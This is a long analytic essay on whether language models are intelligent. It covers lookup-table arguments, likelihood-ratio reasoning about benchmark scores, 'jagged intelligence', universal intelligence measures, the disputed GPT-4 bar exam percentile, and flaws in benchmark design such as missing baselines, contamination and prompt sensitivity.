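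Block, like Maudlin, answers that physical possibility doesn't matter, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot, who say that Turing never offered a definition and needed only the claim that if a machine does well at his game in the actual world, it thinks. A lookup table that physically cannot exist is not a counterexample to this claim, or to the inference that Chen and his co-authors draw.

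Block also suggests a smaller machine that might be physically possible. It could use a vocabulary of 850 words and store a branching tree instead of separate conversations. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since real people misread sentences, get bored and change the subject. A moderate number of stored replies, plus tricks like ELIZA's, might match them. Block offers no evidence that this would work for an hour, and ELIZA's tricks alone fell well short in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

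The physical limits don't rule out a lookup table for a published benchmark, however. A table of 198 letters would get full marks on GPQA Diamond. Nobody thinks that leading models contain only such a table, but a high score on a fixed set of public questions can't by itself show how much a model relied on memory. Testing the model on new questions can show this, because a table would have no entries for them.

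McDermott argues that Block's giant table might be intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by calculating results in advance and storing them. If a computer model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into Block's table without a team of writers. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the model, and he thinks it might be equally intelligent, though it would run out of replies after an hour. He thinks Block's readers pay too much attention to the trivial search program and too little to the table as a whole.

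McDermott has a point about the writers, because the answers needn't come from people. It's less clear that the table would still be thinking. A printed table of logarithms contains the results of much arithmetic, but looking up a logarithm doesn't repeat that arithmetic. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article on Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

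Shieber accepts that intelligence doesn't follow logically from passing a Turing test, but argues that the test can still show that a machine meets the further conditions critics demand. One such condition is compactness. A machine that keeps up a long conversation can't have stored all the possible replies, so it must have some compact way of producing them. In a proposal McDermott describes, Dowe and Hajek would make compactness an explicit requirement.

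Language models meet this condition to some degree, since they are tiny compared with Block's table. Block also accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. His argument therefore shows that the same score can mean different things depending on how a system produced it, but not that language models lack intelligence.

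### What a score predicts

Pigeons provide a real example of this last point. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to Chen and his co-authors, describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen. A child who could do this would presumably know many other things about people, but we wouldn't assume the same of a pigeon.

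They also describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but the two groups used different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict. The models tended to classify the source confidently, even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain. Someone who knew only how often the ratings matched would have expected the models to be as cautious as the people.

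In a related argument, Melanie Mitchell says that we infer wider ability from a person's exam score because we have long experience with people, and that this inference may not hold for a machine that reached the same score in a different way.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also offer weaker evidence. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see economically meaningful returns. But profits also depend on costs, regulation and how firms organise their work, so slow returns are weak evidence about whether a model is intelligent. They also say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. That claim has become harder to maintain if Anthropic's account of its model's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is accurate.

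The argument about prediction is stronger, and a likelihood ratio makes it more exact. This ratio is the chance of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of the same result if it is false. Here the result is a high score, and the hypothesis is that the test-taker has wide ability, meaning ability that extends well beyond the test. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

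Suppose that half of a group of 100 people have wide ability, and that people with wide ability have a 0.8 chance of getting a high score, while people without it have a 0.02 chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40. We would expect high scores from 40 of the 50 people with wide ability and one of the 50 without it, so a person with a high score has wide ability in 40 cases out of 41, or about 98%.

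Now suppose there are 100 machines, and again half have wide ability. A machine with wide ability still has a 0.8 chance of a high score, but one without it has a 0.5 chance, because training can supply the skill on its own. So 40 machines with wide ability and 25 without it get high scores. A high score is only 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely with wide ability as without it. It raises the chance that a machine has wide ability from 50% to just 62% (40 out of 65), while the same score is nearly conclusive for a person.

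The same reasoning applies to a student who memorized last year's answers, so it isn't a prejudice against machines. Turing's demand for equal treatment requires the same rule of inference for people and machines, but that rule can lead to different conclusions when they get their scores in different ways.

Chen and his co-authors could reply that they never relied on one test. Likelihood ratios multiply when tests are independent, so five high scores with a ratio of 1.6 each give a combined ratio of about 10.5 and raise the probability from 50% to 91%. Dhar and her co-authors offer a more formal result that also supports using more tests. If a researcher tests a model on n tasks instead of one, the bound on the difference between its measured error and its average error over the whole population of tasks shrinks by a factor of about the square root of n, so with 25 tasks it would be about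 five times tighter.

Both calculations rest on assumptions that real benchmarks may not meet. Dhar and her co-authors assume that the benchmark tasks come from the same population as the tasks the model will later work on. But benchmark makers tend to choose questions with short answers that a program can check, rather than drawing tasks at random from everything people do.

Similarly, the multiplication is valid only if, among machines without wide ability, a high score on one test does not make a high score on another more likely. If all five tests consist of exam questions, and developers have trained the machine heavily on exam questions, that training may explain all five scores. In the extreme case, any machine that does well on one test does well on all of them, and the last four scores add no evidence to the first.

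The table gives the probability of wide ability after five high scores, for someone who starts at 50% and for a sceptic who starts at 10%. In the middle row, the tests form two groups with separate causes.

| Causes of the five high scores | Combined ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| Two separate causes | 2.6 | 72% | 22% |
| Five independent causes | 10.5 | 91% | 54% |

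Two people can agree about every score and still disagree about general intelligence, because they started with different expectations or disagree about how much the tests have in common. Wide ability would lead to high scores across many tests, but those scores are weaker evidence for it if training on similar questions could explain the pattern just as well.

A defender can also dispute the 0.5. It may be about right for an exam with many published practice papers, but it looks too high for a previously unsolved research problem. Suppose a machine without wide ability would succeed on some new kind of task only one time in ten. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and a single success would raise the probability from 50% to 89%, almost as far as five independent exams would. In these terms, Chollet advises looking for tasks on which training alone would rarely be enough.

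## The view that the intelligence is strong but not human in its pattern

A researcher can believe that language models are intelligent and still doubt that their intelligence resembles ours. Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft took this position in 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tested an early version of GPT-4 on new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they found its performance "strikingly close to human-level" in all of these fields. Because of this breadth, they described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI.

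According to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", GPT-4 made up facts, had trouble with some mathematical tasks, and was far from being able to do everything a person can. The paper's claim about GPT-4's intelligence did not imply that it had motives or goals. The paper described its "patterns of intelligence" as "decidedly not human-like".

The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of its success came from having seen similar problems. Memorisation could also explain the odd pattern of results. A model that had memorised many hard problems and few easy ones would solve hard tasks and fail easy ones, so a non-human pattern is no evidence for strong intelligence.

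### Why a model's abilities might come in other bundles

In people, abilities go together because evolution gave everyone roughly the same brain, everyone learns to move a body through the same physical world, and schools teach subjects in order. A girl who can solve quadratic equations can also tell whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, because her teachers covered decimals first and she has used them ever since.

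Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a review of 2025 that evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers shape language models to imitate human text, earn rewards for solving puzzles and win users' votes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says that training on the puzzles leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning to people. He expects models to be unusually strong in and around mathematics and coding, where a program can easily check the answers. Such training does not ensure that a model learns decimals before equations.

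If that is right, we can't infer from a model's failure to compare two decimals that it can't do algebra, or from its success at algebra that it can compare decimals. The second point is a problem for anyone who calls the models' intelligence strong and general, because they also infer this from successes. Defenders of this view therefore need more tests than Chen and his co-authors do to conclude that the models' intelligence is general.

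The argument also shows only that a model's abilities could be grouped differently from a person's. Different causes sometimes produce similar results. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have much the same shape, though one is a fish and the other a mammal. Studies of whether abilities correlate across models are a more direct test.

### How "jagged" came into use

The usual word for the non-human pattern, "jagged", comes from a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half developed ideas for new products, a task the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. The others used figures and interviews to work on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned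 consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in writing prompts.

| Help | Quality of product work | Correct on the business problem | Coherence of the business answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38 | 84% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and instruction | 5.86 | 60% | 7.33 |

On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 did better and finished about 25% faster. On the business problem, their answers were more coherent but more often wrong, and those who had received instruction did worst. The consultants knew both kinds of work well and seemed to find the two tasks about equally hard, but they often couldn't tell where GPT-4 would fail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the line between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Their experiment measured people working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 itself. It included only one task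 beyond the frontier, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces this use to his post of 25 July 2024, *Jagged Intelligence*. He introduced the phrase as his own term for models that solve complex mathematical problems but "struggle with some very dumb problems". His examples include a model's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and a model's count of two r's in "barrier". Three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied with a link to that study, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across it before.

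By April 2026 the phrase had reached general news readers through Metz's *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), which credits Karpathy with it. Economists have adopted it too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats the unevenness as a problem for users. A small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use if nobody knows where it is weak.

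People have weak spots too, but we are used to them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who puts off work, gets a D halfway through the course and then works harder. It argues that the type of failures models have is a bigger problem than the number, because people can't anticipate them or work around them.

People would also look jagged if they were compared with a pocket calculator, since they can recognise a face in a crowd but can't multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads. A jagged model can therefore be either more or less intelligent than people.

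### Measures that leave people out

If the human profile is only one of many, a definition of intelligence should perhaps not mention people. Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to write such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They point out that an IQ score compares one person with a group of people, which makes little sense for machines whose performance may differ by many orders of magnitude. Some IQ tests also include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for any computer. Tests that compare animals can also be unfair. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights could underestimate them.

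Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game. Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

Here V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

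A single number for intelligence can't describe an agent's pattern of abilities, even when the measure isn't based on humans. An invented example with only two environments shows this. If K is 3 for the first environment and 5 for the second, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1. Agent B expects 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.1. The formula rates the two agents as equally intelligent, although B does well in the second environment and A gets no reward there.

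*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the formula a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Like Chollet's, the formula depends on shortest programs. A program's length varies with the programming language, so the measure still depends on a human choice of language.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but chess has proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people. They think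 we overlook this because we can't see our own blind spots. They see no reason to expect the most capable machines to be good at the same range of tasks as we are.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected to this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every possible environment. He argued that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

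The reply describes real limits, but it sets a standard that no finite machine could meet. By that standard neither a mathematician nor a pocket calculator is general, so the word no longer distinguishes them. The chess example also leaves out that people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Someone who loses at chess and then builds a machine that wins has shown something close to the generality Hassabis means. Still, the human profile could be one among many even if people are general.

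Critics can then ask what "general" means once people are no longer the measure. Goldfeder and his co-authors would drop the word and measure how fast a system learns new tasks. Their goal is what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. But this definition still refers to people, and they leave open what counts as useful.

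*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) still defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, in ten areas taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. The paper compares overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine. This comparison suggests an answer to the critics, because engineers took the unit from horses but use it for machines that work differently. Human performance could likewise set the level and breadth a machine has to reach without requiring it to have our strengths and weaknesses. However, horsepower measures a single physical quantity, and it's far from certain that a machine's intelligence is a single quantity.

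The comparison doesn't settle how many weak spots a system can have and still be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the worst ones as bottlenecks on the way to AGI. Models that can't keep learning have a kind of amnesia, and looking things up in documents hides this weakness without removing it. Chen and his co-authors, who set no exact threshold, think models have already reached AGI. So two groups can agree that a model is jagged but disagree about whether it's general, and further tests won't resolve this until they agree on a threshold.

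### Failures that mislead

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways in which using humans as the standard can lead researchers to judge models unfairly. The first is to assume that a model that fails a task must lack the ability being tested. Psychologists don't assume this about people. A nervous student may fail an exam on a subject she knows well, and someone who can't solve a problem in his head may solve it with pen and paper.

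Researchers found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the people had faced.

A model's answer can also depend on how much computing time it gets. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks into jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A test that allowed only a few repetitions would have missed this ability.

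This kind of explanation could excuse almost any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf accept it only if the obstacle lowers performance and has nothing to do with the ability in question. The excuse doesn't work for a riddle from Salesforce, a software company. A man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat that holds him and three other things, so they can all cross at once. Two leading reasoning models of the time gave the long solution to the traditional riddle, in which the boat is smaller. The whole task is to notice the size of the boat, so the failure counts against them.

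The second unfairness is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model might add numbers by a procedure that no person would follow. Millière and Rathkopf say the model can add if the procedure works for new numbers, but can't if it only stores a list of sums. Block made a similar point about his table.

Supporters of this view accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since we have no other clear examples of thinking in language. They want researchers to use these abilities as a guide and revise the list as they learn how models work. The resulting categories might have no names in human psychology. This approach is sensible, but it makes the view harder to refute. If researchers may redraw the categories after seeing a model's results, they can nearly always find a set in which the model looks competent. A new category is justified only if it predicts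 results that nobody has seen yet.

### Whether the gaps will close

Jaggedness may simply be a feature of young technology. Karpathy's examples are from 2024, and the best models of 2026 answer nearly all the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single attempt, though not consistently when the questions are repeated. If developers keep fixing weak spots, the jaggedness may soon disappear.

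But developers could remove every embarrassing failure by raising a model's scores in all areas, without making its profile more human. As an invented example, suppose that people score 50 in mathematics, law and planning, and that a model scores 90, 60 and 20. If the next model gains 40 points in each area, it scores 130, 100 and 60. It now beats people in all three areas, so its users see fewer strange failures, but its best and worst areas are still 70 points apart.

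The little evidence on ability profiles fits this view. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a number of AI systems. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall level, but all the systems had profiles of much the same shape. Language, social understanding, and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. If progress made profiles more even, the best systems should have had more even profiles than the others. However, the comparison doesn't follow a single line of models over time, and the systems may resemble each other because their developers use similar methods.

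*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect unevenness to last. It treats training as a limited total amount of change to the network. If developers keep devoting most of that change to a few abilities, the gains must be uneven, and favouring one ability takes something away from the others unless they share useful structure. The proof assumes that developers will continue to train so unevenly but doesn't show that they will, nor does it show how much structure different abilities share. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in some areas and fell behind it in others, which is consistent with the theory.

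Some researchers think the cause is more fundamental than the budget. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), writes that the unhuman failures have persisted as models have improved. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". LeCun and his co-authors blame generating text one token at a time, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step chain is error-free only 37% of the time.

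That calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. People do correct theirs, and *Cognitive Dark Matter* mentions learning during a task and sudden insight as reasons they may become less likely to fail as they go on. According to Karpathy's review, models trained to reason now go back over their work too. The argument from accumulating errors is therefore much weaker than it was, but self-correction doesn't answer Sutskever's separate point about generalisation.

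### Human text, human habits

One objection is to the premise that models come from a wholly different process. Models don't share our bodies or history, but almost everything they learn from is a record of what people have said and thought. Sutskever himself argued in 2023 that a network which predicts text well has to learn about people, including their "hopes, dreams, and motivations". On this view, training on human text makes models partly human-like, and better prediction should make them more so. Researchers have even trained a model called Centaur to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments.

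Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review evidence on how well language models keep track of what other people believe. In the standard test, a character puts an object in one place, and somebody moves it while the character is away. Children begin to understand at about four to six that the character will look in the old place. GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind, but it had probably seen those tests in training. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then wrote forty new tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. On another new set, it scored about 10 percentage points below people.

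Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In the original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In his version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, often still answered as if the label had fooled her. Keller and Eisenmann report a later study in which many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Apparently the model could work out a character's belief from what she sees, but had failed to infer from "transparent" that she could see the popcorn.

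Mitchell would attribute that gap to the lack of a body and of any engagement with the world, and the result fits her explanation. It also fits the rival claim, because the part that worked was about beliefs, which people write about constantly, while they seldom write that one can see through a transparent bag. Training on text may therefore make models human-like where people put their thinking into words, but not where they take things for granted.

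If so, the newer kind of training could have the opposite effect. A program that checks a proof rewards any method that works, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Models could then become more human-like in conversation and less so in mathematics.

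## What a score "at human level" compares

All three views rely on comparisons between models and people. For a comparison to be meaningful, researchers must specify which people they mean, as the several baselines for GPQA showed. The people and the model must also have answered the same questions under similar conditions, and the gap between their scores must be too large to be due to chance. Finally, the questions must call on the same ability in both, which is the hardest requirement to check.

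### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a comparison with humans depends on which people are chosen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile, meaning that around 90% of test-takers scored lower. Its previous model, GPT-3.5, was at about the 10th.

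The bar exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half of the points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and half are for six essays and two longer written tasks, such as drafting a memo. For *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 official questions from past exams. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against a human average of about 68%, and its written answers averaged 4.2 points out of 6. Its total score was comfortably above 270 points, and most states that use the exam require no more than that to pass.

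The percentile is less reliable. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the examiners don't publish percentiles for this exam and that OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The figure matches a chart from Illinois for February 2019, on which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The 90th percentile therefore compares GPT-4 mainly with people who had failed at least once.

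Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups. The table gives GPT-4's estimated percentile in each.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and fail, and about 62 score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (The article's abstract gives 48%.) The same answers place GPT-4 above nine in ten people or below more than half, depending on the comparison group.

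These percentiles are estimates too. Martínez knew the average score of first-time candidates but not the spread, so he assumed a bell curve and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. For the written part, he assumed that everyone who scored below 135 out of 200 failed the whole exam. He admits that this is implausible, since good multiple-choice results can make up for weak essays, so the 15th percentile estimate is less certain than the others. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion. The exact percentiles may well be wrong, but the February group is still a poor choice for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers.

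The written score of 140 is also open to doubt. Official graders follow a detailed scoring guide and practise on 30 sample essays until they agree. Lawyers from the research team first graded GPT-4's essays without this guide, comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland and knowing that a machine had written them. Independent lawyers then graded samples without knowing this, and their scores were as high or higher. That is reassuring, but they had no official guide either. Martínez calculates that if the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written part.

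GPT-4 would still have passed, with 289 points. The claim that it passed the bar exam holds despite the criticism because passing depends on a fixed mark, not on who else took the exam. Candidates gain little by scoring above that mark, so some could probably have done better if they had needed to. Their percentiles are therefore a weaker measure of ability than percentiles from a competitive exam would be.

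### How often benchmarks have these faults

GPT-4 had a human baseline, but Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that most benchmarks for language models don't. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark was defined, built and scored.

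| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Estimated uncertainty or tested differences statistically | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 78.2% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness.

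The lack of statistics matters most when a model scores close to the human baseline. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and its experts scored 81.3%. If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, a model that gets 85% right has a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. Its success rate on all such questions could easily be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so we can't safely conclude that it beats the experts. But chance would hardly explain the 15-point lead of a model that scores 96%.

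Few benchmarks are random samples, however. In 12.3% of cases, the makers took all their questions from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test models. People sit it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy and leave more time for the mathematics. The test therefore contains hardly any of the large numbers on which language models tend to make mistakes, and a high score doesn't predict how a model will do on those.

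When two experts assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024. Its percentages therefore describe academic practice through 2024, and company benchmarks may be better or worse.

### When the same question tests different abilities

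An exam that measures people's ability well measures a model's equally well only if it has what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if equally able members of either group have the same chance of getting each score. A reasoning test written in difficult English isn't invariant between native speakers and recent immigrants, because an immigrant who reasons as well as a native speaker will get a lower score.

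Suppose a probability exam asks how many people must be in a room before it is more likely than not that two of them share a birthday. A student who has never seen the question can start from the chance that all the birthdays differ. The second person's birthday differs from the first's with probability 364/365, the third's differs from both with probability 363/365, and so on. The product of these fractions first drops below a half at the 23rd person, so the answer is 23. A model might go through the same steps, but the puzzle is famous and its training text will contain the answer many times. The question therefore tests this student's reasoning but may test only the model's memory.

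An examiner could find out by setting the question on a planet with a 500-day year. The method stays the same, but the answer becomes 27, which few books contain. Today's best models can probably solve the new version, since they have read about the method as well as the answer, but nobody could learn whether they can from the original question.

The bar exam has the same problem on a larger scale. People take it closed-book, whereas GPT-4 learned from so much text that it can in effect take the exam "open-book", as Martínez puts it.

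Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored about 20 percentage points above the average student in evidence and 18 above in contracts, but 6 below in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. We might expect a candidate who was simply somewhat better than average to be somewhat better in every subject, so this unevenness hints that the exam works differently for models. It is only a hint, because individual students also have strong and weak subjects, which an average conceals, and with fewer than 30 questions per subject, luck alone can easily shift a result by 9 points.

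*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from inside the models. The researchers defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. They used these questions to find the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that mattered most for each ability in a given model. Then they set the most important 1% or so of the candidate parameters to zero and ran ordinary benchmarks again. They measured a benchmark's dependence on an ability by dividing the loss in score by the intact model's lead over guessing. For example, if a model scored 70% on a four-option test and 52% with its deduction parameters set to zero, the dependence would be (70 − 52) ÷ (70 − 25) = 0.4.

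One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, success on GSM8K depended most on recalling facts and on understanding how the things in a text are related. It depended only moderately on quantitative reasoning, the ability most people would assume the problems test. This is a reason not to trust a benchmark's label, but it doesn't show that the model differs from people. Children also have to understand the story before they can do the arithmetic, and researchers can't disable a child's deductive reasoning to make the same comparison. Several abilities may also share the same parameters, in which case the method can't separate them cleanly.

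Measurement invariance also assumes that people and models share an ability that the test measures. This assumption carries little risk for a narrow skill like adding numbers, where it is fairly clear what counts as having the skill. It is much riskier for reasoning or for intelligence as a whole, where Dhar and colleagues reject it.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the simplest way a test of reasoning can become a test of memory. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of its exam questions in training, so the company also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI dropped that benchmark from its results. It had deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of GSM8K's practice problems, and it marked the model's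 92% score on that benchmark with an asterisk.

Katz and colleagues asked OpenAI to look for their bar exam questions in the training data, and the company found none. Outsiders can't verify this because OpenAI has never published the data. Even an honest search for the exam's exact wording can miss other places where the model read the answers, as the birthday puzzle shows. Bean and colleagues warn that memorised fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can undermine a result just as the question itself can.

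A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. When a test becomes popular, developers try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score, so after some years their methods suit that test especially well. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason, though gradually fitting methods to the test might produce a similar drop. Benchmark makers can guard against both problems by keeping some questions secret or by having a program generate new ones for every test. A program could easily vary the birthday puzzle, for example, by changing the length of the year each time.

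### Tests that hide ability

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with two different prompts. One was only "Please answer the following question". The other contained instructions to respond as if taking the bar exam, an answer format and several sample questions with explained solutions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the full one. Changing the prompt affected its percentile about as much as changing the comparison group did. With the full prompt, GPT-4 rose from the 64th to the 87th percentile among first-time candidates, and from the 48th to the 82nd among those who passed.

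Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The full prompt probably gives a better measure of GPT-4's competence, and it is closer to how people take the exam. A typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, and most have paid for a test-preparation course and seen hundreds of sample questions. A model with the bare prompt is not told what kind of answer the examiner wants. Lampinen's models were in much the same position until they were given a few examples, after which they caught up with people on nested sentences.

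Answer formats can also hide a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for computer data. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the model can handle the format, and letting it try again if it can't.

In an experiment by Phuong and colleagues, a model's best results came from answers it was unlikely to give. Someone who ran the test once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks, although it occasionally could. Whether rare successes should count depends on the claim being made. They are relevant to what a model might do if a million people used it, but a single user who needs one correct answer can't rely on them.

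Researchers can also be too generous to the model. If they try fifty prompts on the exam and report the best score, they have given the model fifty attempts where a person gets one. OpenAI avoided this by choosing its procedure using one set of exams and reporting results on others. Sample answers can also teach a model a new method, in which case the score partly measures how well it copies.

Test conditions can hide people's ability too. Bar candidates have an average of 1 minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question, and many would do better with an hour. Researchers comparing competence should relax the limits that hold back people or models. A law firm choosing a person or a model for a task cares more about performance, so it should keep the limits that apply in its office.

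### What a fair comparison reports

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how models do on chemistry and biology tests, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the conditions, including what resources the participants could use, and any difference between the people's test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of reference.

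Most of this would apply equally to law or mathematics. The faults described above suggest also reporting the exact prompt and how the researchers chose it, the number of attempts, the margin of error on both scores, and the result of a search for the questions in the training data. For GPT-4, such a report would have put the score at roughly the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates rather than in the top 10% of test-takers. It would have listed the multiple-choice and written results separately and mentioned that unofficial graders had marked the essays.

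Developers have been slow to report this much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all of them.

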